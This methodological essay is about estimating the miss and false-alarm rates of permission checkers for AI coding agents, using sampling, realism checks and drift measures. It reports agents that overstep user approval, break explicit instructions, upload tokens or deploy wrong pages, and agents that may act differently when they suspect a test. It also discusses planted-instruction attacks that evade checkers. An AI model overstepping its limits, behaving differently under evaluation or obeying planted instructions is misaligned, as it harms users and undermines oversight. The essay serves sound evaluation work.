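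Much of the saving comes from skipping ordinary driving rather than from importance sampling. Ordinary driving includes 7.64 miles for every lane change in which the gap is closing, and the simulation skips nearly all of those miles. For conflicts, importance sampling cut the number of simulated lane changes from about 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the 2,770-fold reduction came from leaving out the driving between lane changes. A firm that samples from its own log should therefore expect gains closer to the factor of 16, or to the smaller gains in the three-stratum example, than to the thousands in the table.

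Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, extended the method from single lane changes to traffic with many cars. The surrounding cars behave as recorded drivers do, except that at selected moments a neural network makes one of them attempt a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability. The weight of a test is the product of p/q over its steps. In a two-lane highway simulation, the method reduced the number of tests needed from 190 million to 91,000. The raw crash rate in the hostile traffic was 0.32% per test, about 20,000 times the natural rate of 0.000016%, but after weighting it agreed with the natural rate.

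They then tested a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks. The estimates stabilized to within 30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic.

In one of their experiments, the network learned from traffic that it was controlling. The raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. A red team could make the same mistake if it judged a test set by how many failures it contains, because the team might have found many copies of one failure and neglected the others.

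Identifying dangerous events was easier in these studies than it is for the firm, because a simulator detects a crash automatically, while people have to decide whether a tool call was dangerous. But the vehicle tests are only as realistic as their model of human drivers. The firm can draw from a complete list of the month's real calls, so it knows every sampling probability exactly.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, worked on a problem closer to the firm's. They had 10,000 images representing real use, and people could label only a few. Their method, DeepEST, picks the first image at random. After that, it usually picks images that the neural network is likely to get wrong, based on the network's low confidence or how much the image differs from the training data. One time in five it picks at random, so every image has some chance of selection.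 It records these chances and corrects for them in the estimate.

The experiments tested several versions of DeepEST on five combinations of network and image set, with 200 labels each time and 30 repetitions. The most accurate network misclassified 95 of its 10,000 images. Random samples of 200 contained 1.9 of these errors on average, and when the random samples were small, 18 of the 30 repetitions found no errors and so estimated the accuracy at 100%. The version of DeepEST that relied on the network's confidence found 44.6 errors on average, but its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true accuracy) was about 1.2 times that of random sampling. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data found 11.9 errors but had about an eighth of the mean squared error.

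The sample that finds the most failures may not give the best estimate, so the firm should decide which it wants before it divides up the labels. Oversampling also helps less when failures are common. In the combination where the network misread 30% of the images, the combined version still found nearly twice as many errors as random sampling, but its mean squared error was about 1.5 times that of random sampling. The firm's dangerous calls are far rarer, at 0.05%, and oversampling helps most when failures are rare.

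### Where dangerous actions come from

Even a well-designed sample gives the firm only about 80 dangerous calls a month, nearly all from A. The firm can collect more from other sources, but only some of those calls have a known sampling probability.

| Source | How an action gets in | Sampling probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sample of the log | Random draw | Known |
| Flagged sessions | A detector selects the session | Known if the firm reviews all flagged sessions or a random share, but zero for unflagged ones |
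| Incident log | Somebody notices the action and reports it | Unknown, and probably higher for visible damage |
| Ambiguous tasks | Testers write vague requests and an agent acts on them | None, because the testers choose the mix |
| Red-team cases | Somebody searches for failures | None |
| Synthetic insertions | Testers place a written action in a recorded session | Known for the session if they draw it at random, but none for the action |

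An incident log has the most convincing cases. Anthropic's log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. But counts from such a log can be badly misleading. Suppose people notice 60% of wrongful deletions and 5% of cases where an agent granted too much access. If the log had 12 deletions and two access grants, the actual totals would be about 20 deletions and 40 access grants, making access grants twice as common as deletions.

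The firm can estimate how much its incident log leaves out by comparing it with the stratified sample. If eight of the 80 dangerous calls found in A also appear in the log, the log contains about 10% of the dangerous calls in A, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 19%. This estimate is rough, but it is better than treating the log as complete.

A sample of flagged sessions is easier to correct. It leaves out the sessions that the detector didn't flag, but the firm could also review a random 2% of those and give each a weight of 50. The flagged and unflagged sessions would then be two strata.

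The actions in the other three sources have no sampling probability, because nobody drew them from real use. Synthetic insertions, such as those of Apollo Research, come closest to a real sample, since an evaluator can pick the session and moment at random, which makes the surroundings realistic. But the evaluator still chooses how often to insert the action. The study with 1,053 paid testers put one dangerous command in every session, so it can't show how often agents propose such commands.

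A firm can use sources without sampling probabilities to help estimate a miss rate if it takes the class frequencies from elsewhere. Suppose the firm estimates from the stratified sample that 60% of dangerous calls are unauthorised changes or deletions, 30% send data to the wrong place and 10% are something else. If larger written test sets give miss rates of 20%, 6% and 30% for these classes, the overall estimate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.1 × 30% = 16.8%. This assumes that the written cases in each class are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

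### Frequency against worst case

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may go further than the user would approve while trying to help, or misjudge what a command will affect. It may follow instructions that somebody planted in material it reads. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice.

Well-meant oversteps and misjudgements have frequencies, much as faults in ordinary software do. These frequencies depend on the model, the tasks and the users. If those stay the same, next month's mix will probably resemble last month's, and the weighted miss rate is a reasonable forecast.

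An adversary's actions have no such stability, because the adversary can choose them based on what it knows about the checker. Suppose the firm's checker misses 2%, 5% and 40% of the attacks in three classes, which made up 70%, 25% and 5% of last month's attempts. The weighted miss rate is 4.7%. If attackers learn that the third class works, they will stop using the others, and the miss rate will rise to 40% although the checker hasn't changed. If the firm then fixes the weakness, they will switch to other attacks again.

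The rule of three fails for the same reason, since it assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. The 720 failed planted-instruction attempts against each of Anthropic's models in auto mode would put the upper limit at 3/720, or 0.4%. If each of the 72 scenarios counts only once, the limit is 3/72, or 4.2%. Either figure applies only to scenarios like those 72, and an attacker can look for a different one. An agent with a goal of its own would raise a similar problem, because months of acceptable calls may not be independent evidence about what it will do when circumstances change.

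For these two causes, the firm should report a miss rate for each class of action, with the number of cases, and name the worst class. It should not average these rates with those for oversteps and misjudgements, because a large number of easy cases could hide a serious weakness.

The worst miss rate in a test can be high by chance. Suppose a checker's true miss rate is 10% in each of ten classes, and the firm tests 20 cases per class. There is about a 76% chance that at least one class will show a miss rate of 20% or more. The firm should test the worst class again with new cases before it reports the figure or spends money on a fix. The test also covers only the classes that the testers thought of, so it may leave out a worse one. Owen makes the same point about importance sampling, where an analyst can oversample every way of failing "that we know of".

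Zhao and colleagues argue that worst-case testing of cars gives too little information about real risk, and may be an unfair way to compare designs, because it ignores how likely each scenario is. The argument is stronger for cars than for attacks on agents, because other drivers are rarely trying to cause a crash. But it partly applies to agents too. A checker with one severe weakness that nobody exploits may lead to less harm than a checker that fails moderately often against daily attacks, and a firm with a limited budget has to choose between them.

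Someone who takes this view could add that attack rates can be estimated, or at least bounded. The firm's agents make 30,000 outside requests a month. Suppose security staff inspected everything those requests returned and found no planted instructions. By the rule of three, at most about one result in 10,000 contains them, so the firm should expect no more than three attempts next month. Even if the agent obeyed all three and the checker missed 40% of the resulting actions, at most about one attack a month would succeed. The firm can then compare the risk from attacks with the 25 or so oversteps and mistakes it expects the checker to miss.

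The bound is most believable for untargeted attacks, such as instructions left on public web pages for any agent that reads them. No single firm has much influence on how common these are, and a security company that monitors many firms could notice when the rate changes. The bound is much weaker for an attacker who has chosen this firm, because they may have made no attempts last month and could make hundreds next month. The firm would have to limit those attempts by other means, such as restricting which outside sources its agents can read.

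## Checking that the test set resembles deployment

The invented firm's log contains too few dangerous calls to test the checker thoroughly, so testers have to write some. Written cases can differ from real ones in ways nobody intended, and a system can score well by reacting to those differences. This happened in the 1998 and 1999 DARPA evaluations of intrusion detectors, whose background traffic Axelsson suspected was too uniform.

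### Artificial traffic in the DARPA evaluations

Real network traffic contains passwords and private mail, so Lincoln Laboratory generated both the attacks and the innocent background traffic. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) describes more than 200 attacks of 58 types on a test bed that imitated a small government site. The detectors raised fewer than ten false alarms a day. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann) describes the background traffic as "realistic".

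In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh questioned whether the laboratory had shown that its traffic was realistic. It had matched the frequencies of words and word pairs in email, but had published no evidence that detectors would raise as many false alarms on the artificial traffic as on real traffic. Real networks also carry a lot of harmless anomalies, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, which the laboratory apparently left out. Probes were by far the most common kind of attack in practice, but the test had 64 of them, compared with 114, 34 and 99 attacks in the other three categories. McHugh accepted that these differences might not matter, but argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment have to show that it didn't affect the outcome.

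Three years later, *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed that it did matter. Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector "that could not possibly work". It read a single byte of each packet that opened a connection, recorded which values occurred in attack-free training traffic, and raised an alarm at any new value. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it found 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which was about as good as the best systems in the original evaluation. When they mixed in an equal duration of traffic from a university server, the detector found no attacks.

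The way the laboratory made the data explains this. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in its attack-free traffic, compared with 24,924 in the university's sample, which had about four times as many connections. A new address in the artificial data therefore usually meant an attack, whereas a real public web server gets new visitors all the time. Attacks could also be detected from another byte, a counter that stops lost packets from circulating forever. Its value was one lower in attack traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different machines.

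Mahoney and Chan's remedy was to keep the artificial attacks and add real background traffic. One of their serious detectors then found 30 attacks instead of 87, but the share of those detections made for a plausible reason rose from 56% to 83%. They judged plausibility by their own rules, which they call somewhat subjective. The remedy also has gaps. For example, the university server received no traffic from telnet, an old remote-login protocol, so mixing couldn't remove any artefacts in the telnet traffic.

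### When the two classes come from different places

If a firm takes acceptable calls from its log but writes the dangerous ones itself, a detector may learn to tell the two sources apart instead of recognizing danger. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, tested detectors of malicious Android apps on two sets. Both contained 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps, which came from Chinese stores in the first set and from Google's store in the second. One well-known detector missed 3.6% of the malicious apps in the first set and 15.4% in the second. The web address of Google's store was among the five features that best identified harmless apps, so the detector had partly learned where an app came from. The problem was hard to see from accuracy, which fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

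Arp and colleagues listed ten such pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias, meaning data that don't represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, the use of information that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. More than half had at least some trouble with laboratory-only evaluation. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 review, still recommends reading the list before designing an experiment.

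The firm can reduce the first problem by having the same people write both acceptable and dangerous cases with the same tools, so that the style of a case no longer reveals its label. To avoid snooping, it should hold back part of the test set before anyone starts to adjust the checker's instructions. A language model can't learn the test set's quirks the way the Android detectors did if nobody trained it on that set, but developers who rewrite the instructions until the score improves can accidentally fit the instructions to those quirks.

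### Replaying, rerunning and generating

| Method | What stays realistic | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded calls | Requests, histories, commands and their frequencies | The agent's reaction to a new verdict, and calls that a newer agent would make |
| Rerun an agent in a copied environment | The agent's reactions, including retries, and the files it starts from | Live services, colleagues and the user's answers |
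| Generate whole sessions | Individual steps, if the generator knows the tools well | Frequencies, oddities and the firm's own rules |

Replay suits the firm's main question, how often a new checker would block acceptable calls, but it can't show what the agent would do after a block. Suppose the old checker approved the tenth call in a session of 50 and the new one blocks it. The 40 later calls were recorded after the tenth call ran. The new checker can still judge each of them with its recorded history, but nobody knows whether the agent would have given up, asked the user or tried a worse command after the block. So the firm can't use replay to estimate how many retries there would be, or how often three refusals in a row would bring in the user.

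To see those reactions, the firm has to run the agent again. It can't safely do so on live systems, and an exact copy of every outside service is seldom possible. OpenAI faced this problem when it wanted to know how a new model would behave before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, kept the beginning of each, and had the new model continue from there. A second language model invented the results of the tool calls, with four aids:

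- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which harmless commands could actually run
- a database of earlier calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Another model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code, so the method may work less well where records have gaps, such as when the target's state is missing.

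Reruns of standard benchmark tasks are much further from real use. *TraceLab* notes that each such task is one isolated request, so it lacks the history that builds up as a developer keeps working in a session. The median real session also has only one request, but the mean is 9.2 and the 99th percentile is 137. Some benchmarks also give the agent only a shell, which changes the mix of tool calls.

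Generated sessions are cheap, private and easy to steer towards rare dangers, but they contain only the kinds of danger the generator produces. In *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into good sequences, such as closing a music app halfway through a task that used it. Advani admits that this "risks circularity", since a detector may learn to spot the particular kinds of mistake GPT-5 inserts. The detector still recognised 86% and 92% of the failures in two sets from other sources, compared with 91% of the inserted ones. However, those two sets contained no normal sessions, so they can't be used to check its false-alarm rate.

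### What R-Judge and ATBench mean by realistic

R-Judge and ATBench are two public datasets for testing whether a model can tell safe agent sessions from unsafe ones. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) collected 569 records for *R-Judge*, 52.7% of them unsafe. They balanced the classes on purpose, so this percentage doesn't show how often sessions are unsafe in real use. Because visible accidents were rare in practice, they took most of the records from earlier safety datasets (414 from a single set of planted-instruction attacks) and wrote some themselves with help from ChatGPT. They call the dataset realistic because it shows agents, users and tools interacting over several turns and has labels from trained people.

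*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 generated sessions, 497 of them unsafe. A planner chose a risk and a set of tools, mostly from public catalogues, and models then wrote the user's request, the tool calls, the results and the agent's replies. Many sessions come in pairs that share a scenario, with the agent failing in one and avoiding or handling the risk in the other. The paper uses "realistic" to mean that the tools exist in the catalogue, that the arguments have the right form, that a language model judged the story plausible and that people agreed. Five reviewers read all 1,000 sessions and changed five verdicts. Three graduate students gave samples an average realism rating of 4.09 out of 5.

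Neither test of realism compares the sessions with real logs, and Li and colleagues warn against treating their distribution as that of deployed agents. The test sessions are much shorter than the real sessions in *TraceLab*, which average 101 tool calls. R-Judge averages 2.6 actions. ATBench averages nine turns, which is probably four or five actions, because Li and colleagues count about twice as many turns in R-Judge as Yuan and colleagues do. An average ATBench session contains about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while a typical request to the model in *TraceLab* includes about 119,000 tokens of earlier context.

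The safe cases are unusual as well. Yuan and colleagues chose situations in which the agent could have caused harm but didn't, and ATBench's safe sessions often contain a danger that the agent handled correctly. Few routine test runs fit either description. GPT-5.4's published scores on ATBench imply that it wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe sessions. That rate is useful for comparing models on difficult cases, which is the set's purpose, but it would poorly predict the rate of false alarms at the firm, where 70% of calls are test runs and folder listings.

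As evidence that their sessions resemble reality, Li and colleagues report that training a small model on 2,000 further generated sessions raised its accuracy on R-Judge from 81.0% to 87.6%. They describe R-Judge as real interaction records, but Yuan and colleagues don't describe their sources that way, and *DRAFT* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as model-written data with human labels. The improvement therefore shows that the training carried over from one artificial set to another.

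Some of the printed ATBench examples also put the planted text in a field named `_injected_instruction`, a label that no attacker would supply. The field appears in both a safe and an unsafe example, so it doesn't reveal the verdict, but it shows the judge where to look.

### Comparing frequencies, lengths and new values

The easiest check is to compare the test set with the firm's log on the share of each operation, the length of sessions and the number of calls since the user's last message. If the firm oversampled anything, it applies the sampling weights first. If outside requests are twice as common in the test set as in the log, for example, the measured false-alarm rate will be too high, because the checker wrongly blocks these requests far more often than other calls.

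Another useful measure, based on the DARPA data, is how quickly new values appear. In the artificial traffic, half of the 29 addresses had appeared within the first 0.1% of the data. In the university's traffic, 53% of the addresses first appeared in the second half. The firm can measure this for folder names, hosts and distinct commands. If new values soon stop appearing in the test set but keep appearing in the log, the test set has too few unfamiliar but harmless actions, and the checker's measured false-alarm rate will probably be too low.

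A test set can match deployment in how often each type of action occurs but not in how those actions combine with other properties. For example, it can contain the right number of pushes but far too many unauthorised ones.

### Training a classifier to find the test cases

A classifier can look for differences that nobody thought to count. The firm mixes equal numbers of test cases and real ones, trains the classifier to tell them apart using half of the cases, and measures its accuracy on the other half. All calls from one session have to go into the same half, or the classifier may just recognise the session. The firm should also give it exactly the text that the checker receives, since a clue in a tool output can't affect a checker that never reads tool outputs.

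An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. With 1,000 held-out cases, chance alone would usually give between 47% and 53%. If the accuracy is a, the share of cases that the classifier labels artificial is 2a − 1 higher in the test set than in the log. An accuracy of 70% means a difference of 40 percentage points. The difference may be harmless, for example if the classifier relies on a different date format. The firm should find out which features the classifier used, correct them and train it again.

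A result near 50% shows only that this particular classifier found no usable difference. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.4 both generated the simulated tool results and served as the classifier, so it may have missed patterns in its own output. Williams and colleagues did try to strengthen the classifier over eight rounds, alternating with improvements to the simulator. Both continuations also followed the same real beginning, so the experiment couldn't reveal an unrealistic choice of tasks.

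The firm should run the check separately for dangerous calls, where it matters most, although it also works least well there. With about 80 real dangerous calls a month and 80 written ones, half of them held out, guessing could easily give an accuracy anywhere from 39% to 61%, so the check would detect only a large difference between the real and written calls.

### Asking experts to guess

People who know the firm's systems can notice things that a classifier trained on a few hundred cases would miss, such as a server the firm retired years ago or a request worded in a way no colleague would use. The firm could show an engineer 20 pairs, each with one real and one written case, and ask which is real and why. An engineer who only guessed would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. The reasons are often more useful than the score, because testers can act on them.

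For ATBench, by contrast, the students rated only generated sessions. Without real sessions for comparison, it's hard to know what the score of 4.09 means, but the students gave user requests the lowest marks of the four aspects they rated. Li and colleagues think this is because a model playing the user tends to put all the background and conditions into one message, while real users write less or spread it over several. This is a serious flaw when testing a permission checker, because a fuller request makes it easier to tell what the user authorised.

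If experts can't tell the test cases from real ones, each case is believable on its own, but the mix of cases could still be wrong. Nobody can judge from 20 pairs whether deletions are ten times too common. Experts would also probably miss a pattern like the DARPA counter that was lower by one.

### Removing the clues

The remaining check tests whether the checker's score depends on features that shouldn't affect its verdict, such as invented company names, the length of the session or a field that announces planted text. Testers list these features, remove or shuffle them in both classes, and run the checker again. If the miss rate rises from 6% to 20%, for example, the original figure depended on those features.

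They can also try the reverse and see how well an absurd rule performs, as Mahoney and Chan did. Suppose every dangerous call written for the test comes within the first ten calls of a session, but only 10% of the acceptable calls do. A rule that blocks the first ten calls of every session would catch all the dangerous calls with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If a checker did no better than this rule, its score would be no evidence that it understood the actions.

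Whether a feature is a clue or real evidence depends on the purpose, as Arp and colleagues point out, so the testers should decide which it is before they see the results. A file's owner is a proper reason to block a deletion, but the owner's being called Alice is not, even if every owner in the dangerous cases has that name. Removing a feature can also damage a case, for example by deleting the only sign that a folder belongs to somebody else. If the score holds up after the listed features are removed, the testers have ruled out reliance on those features only.

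### Agents that suspect a test

When the firm reruns an agent, the agent may suspect a test and take fewer dangerous actions than it would during real work, or it may be more careless because it believes that nothing is real. In either case, the firm would get the wrong base rate and possibly the wrong mix of actions. Replayed calls avoid this problem because the agent chose them during real work. However, the checker is usually a language model too, and it might judge actions differently in an obvious test.

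Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly whether sessions were tests. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the sessions in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mainly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

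A model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted. In alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. When the researchers replayed the beginnings of real conversations and let the model continue, this rate and two other measures of suspicion were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. These were chat conversations, with no files or servers to reproduce. A rerun of coding work could give the agent more to notice, because its files and servers might be copied badly.

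An agent's suspicion can come from the task or from the surroundings. To separate these causes, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code and ran summaries of them in evaluation software. If an agent is suspicious of a real task only in the evaluation software, the testers need to improve the software. If the task causes the suspicion, the agent would probably be just as suspicious in deployment. The result may then still be representative, provided such tasks are as common in the test as in deployment.

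Tests of this ability can contain clues of their own. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell 413 evaluation sessions from 333 deployment sessions. The evaluation sessions include 315 chats and 98 agent sessions, while the deployment sessions include 188 chats and 145 agent sessions. A model that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would be right 62% of the time without using any other information. The benchmark keeps chats and agent sessions separate, but if they are pooled, 62% is a better baseline than 50%.

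The firm should keep the runs in which an agent mentions a test, and report the rates with and without them. Unusual requests are more likely to make an agent suspect a test, and they may also be the ones that lead to dangerous actions. If the firm discarded these runs, the rest could look safer than real work. The remaining runs may also include some in which the agent noticed the test but didn't mention it.

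### Forecasts that real use can check

A test set made from production data can also be checked more strictly, by using it to forecast behaviour in deployment. Williams and colleagues used chat conversations from before each of several model releases to predict how often the new model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the predictions with real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions got the direction right 84% of the time. For the categories that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on the difficult prompts.

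The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but real use produced 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For rare behaviour, the firm may therefore gain more from copying its tools more accurately than from choosing tasks more carefully.

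The firm could write down how many calls it expects a new checker to block in its first month, then count how many it actually blocks. But if little has changed, a correct forecast is weak evidence that the test set resembles deployment. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The firm should therefore compare its forecast with last month's figure, and credit the test set only where it correctly predicted a change from that figure.

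## Allowing for differences between users and change over time

The firm's test set covers one month of work by one group of people using one version of an agent. Its results can go out of date in three ways.

The mix of actions can change, for example if developers who used agents only for ordinary code start using them on servers and databases. The policy can also change. Anthropic recently put sending code or secrets to outside destinations into a category that its checker is designed never to approve, even when the user asks. If the firm's old policy let users authorise such uploads, adopting this rule would mean that some previously acceptable calls count as dangerous, even though the agents behave as before. The agent's behaviour can change too. After an update, it might write one long script to do what used to take twenty separate commands.

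| Change | What stays useful | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of familiar actions | Labelled calls and the error rate for each kind | Reweight the results |
| Policy | Recorded calls | Label the affected calls again |
| Agent's behaviour | Users' requests, and error rates for calls that look as they did before | Record and label new calls |

Reweighting fully corrects a change in the mix, but it corrects a change in behaviour only to the extent that the new agent makes familiar calls more or less often. It can't show how the checker would judge the long script, because no labelled call resembles it.

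Two firms can differ in the same three ways at the same time, so the remedies also apply to results borrowed from elsewhere.

### Experience, expertise and automation

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal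 projects.

These figures may reflect more than the effect of experience, because people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it. The 20% is probably also out of date for new users, now that an automatic check is the default. But the firm should expect its log to change as its staff change. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The longest turns, which had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 since the autumn, became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suspects the new users were part of the reason.

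Users also differ in how much work they get from one request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counted as a beginner. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. If the two groups wrote equally many prompts, experts would account for about 71% of the actions in a random sample.

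Much of that gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic allowed for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point scale came with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. The firm may therefore gain more from grouping calls by kind of work than by user skill.

The work changed quickly over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing roughly doubled, from about 10% to 20%. The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

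In the trace from Zheng and colleagues, 35.8% of tasks started automatically. These were spread fairly evenly over the day, while tasks started by users followed working hours. A sample from office hours would therefore contain too few automatic tasks, and one from a weekend too many. The automatic tasks were also smaller, with a 99th percentile of 16 requests to the model compared with 39 for tasks started by users, so they probably made up less than 35.8% of all calls.

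### Constraint violations in 20,574 coding sessions

The type of mistake also depends on where people use an agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 14,789 sessions that developers had exported to public repositories with 5,785 from the SWE-chat dataset. Some sessions took place in code editors and others on the command line. A language model searched each session for misalignment episodes, in which the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

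The most common episodes were constraint violations, in which the agent broke an explicit instruction. They made up 32% of episodes in code editors and 49% on the command line. Few episodes caused damage, but among those that did, the damage extended beyond the code and the current task in 16% of cases in editors and 41% on the command line. For example, one agent deployed the wrong page to a live website.

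These percentages are shares of episodes, so they don't measure how often violations happened. Editors had about 13 episodes per 100 user messages and the command line had about five. Multiplying the shares by these averages gives roughly four constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and two or three on the command line. Some violations weren't dangerous, such as when an agent asked for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. Of all episodes, 90.5% led only to wasted effort or lost trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

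Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per message, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them. A shift from editors to the command line could raise that share without any change in the agents. Editors supplied about 65% of the episodes. If that fell to 35%, the overall share of constraint violations would rise from 38% to 43%, even if the share in each setting stayed the same. Tang and colleagues fitted the trend separately for editors and the command line, and the share rose in both. The number of violations per message may still have fallen, since episodes became rarer. For example, 45% of ten episodes is fewer than 30% of twenty.

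The study has several limitations. It counts only mistakes that developers complained about in writing. It therefore misses small coding errors that developers fixed without comment, while broken instructions tend to provoke complaints, so the shares of constraint violations may be too high. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs. The two settings also differed in their agents and tasks, so the command line may not be what caused the difference between them.

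Even without knowing the cause, the firm can treat editor sessions and command-line sessions as separate groups and track the share of each. It should also spread its sample over many projects, because problems tended to persist within a repository. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one.

### Reweighting by kind of work

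*Post-stratification* means sorting a sample into groups after drawing it, then weighting each group by its share of the population of interest. Unlike in stratified sampling, the firm doesn't have to plan the groups in advance, but it still needs to know each group's current share.

Suppose the firm's random sample of 10,000 acceptable calls came partly from routine coding and partly from infrastructure work, such as managing servers. A few months later, infrastructure work's share of calls has doubled.

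| Kind of work | Calls sampled | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Share when sampled | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% | 70% | 40% |
| Infrastructure | 3,000 | 26 | 0.87% | 30% | 60% |

If W is a group's share of calls and f its false-alarm rate, the overall rate is the sum of W × f over the groups:

when sampled: 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 0.87% = 0.4%

now: 0.4 × 0.2% + 0.6 × 0.87% = 0.6%

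The firm should now expect about 1,800 false alarms a month instead of 1,200, although the checker hasn't changed. The rates differ because of requests to outside services, which the checker wrongly blocks 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for other calls. If these requests make up about 3% of calls in routine work and 26% in infrastructure work, they produce the rates in the table.

The new estimate is less certain than the old one. Each infrastructure call now counts twice and each routine call 0.57 times, so the result depends heavily on 26 false alarms. A 95% interval for the new rate is about 0.4% to 0.8%.

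The calculation also assumes that the rate within each group has stayed the same. If the earlier infrastructure work was mostly on test servers and the new work is on production databases, the 0.87% estimate may be wrong. The firm can reduce this problem by choosing groups that differ in error rate but are each fairly uniform. Here, it could separate outside requests from all other calls.

Another firm could put its own share of each kind of call into the same formula, provided it trusted the two rates. It couldn't do this with Anthropic's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, because Anthropic gave no separate rates for different kinds of call. Vendors' results would be much more useful to customers if they included a rate for each kind.

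### Work that the firm never sampled

Now suppose the finance department starts using agents to pay invoices, and these calls soon make up 10% of the total. A group's weight is its current share divided by its share of the sample, so the weight for finance calls would be 0.1 divided by zero. No other weight would help, because a weight only sets how much each labelled call counts, and the firm has no labelled finance calls.

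If f is the unknown false-alarm rate for finance calls, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × f. It could be from 0.54%, if the checker never wrongly blocks a finance call, to 10.54%, if it wrongly blocks all of them. If the firm leaves finance out and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, it assumes that f is also 0.6%. Counting invoice payments as infrastructure work would only replace this guess with 0.87%.

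Even a small sample helps. If the firm labelled 300 acceptable finance calls from different sessions and found no false alarms, the upper limit for f would be 1% by the rule of three. The overall rate would then be at most 0.64%, if the 0.6% rate for the other work is right.

### Checking for drift

The firm can compare each month's mix with the mix in its test set before anyone labels a new call. Banks do something similar when they check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they based a credit score. According to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, the most widely used measure is the *population stability index*, or PSI. If q is a group's share in the old data and P its share in the new data, then

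PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P/q)

A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and higher values as a substantial one. When routine work falls from 70% to 40% and infrastructure work rises from 30% to 60%, the index is

(0.4 − 0.7) × ln(0.4/0.7) + (0.6 − 0.3) × ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.17 + 0.21 = 0.38

For comparison, the change Anthropic reported between October and April gives about 0.18 with four groups (fixing code, operating software, analysis and writing, and everything else).

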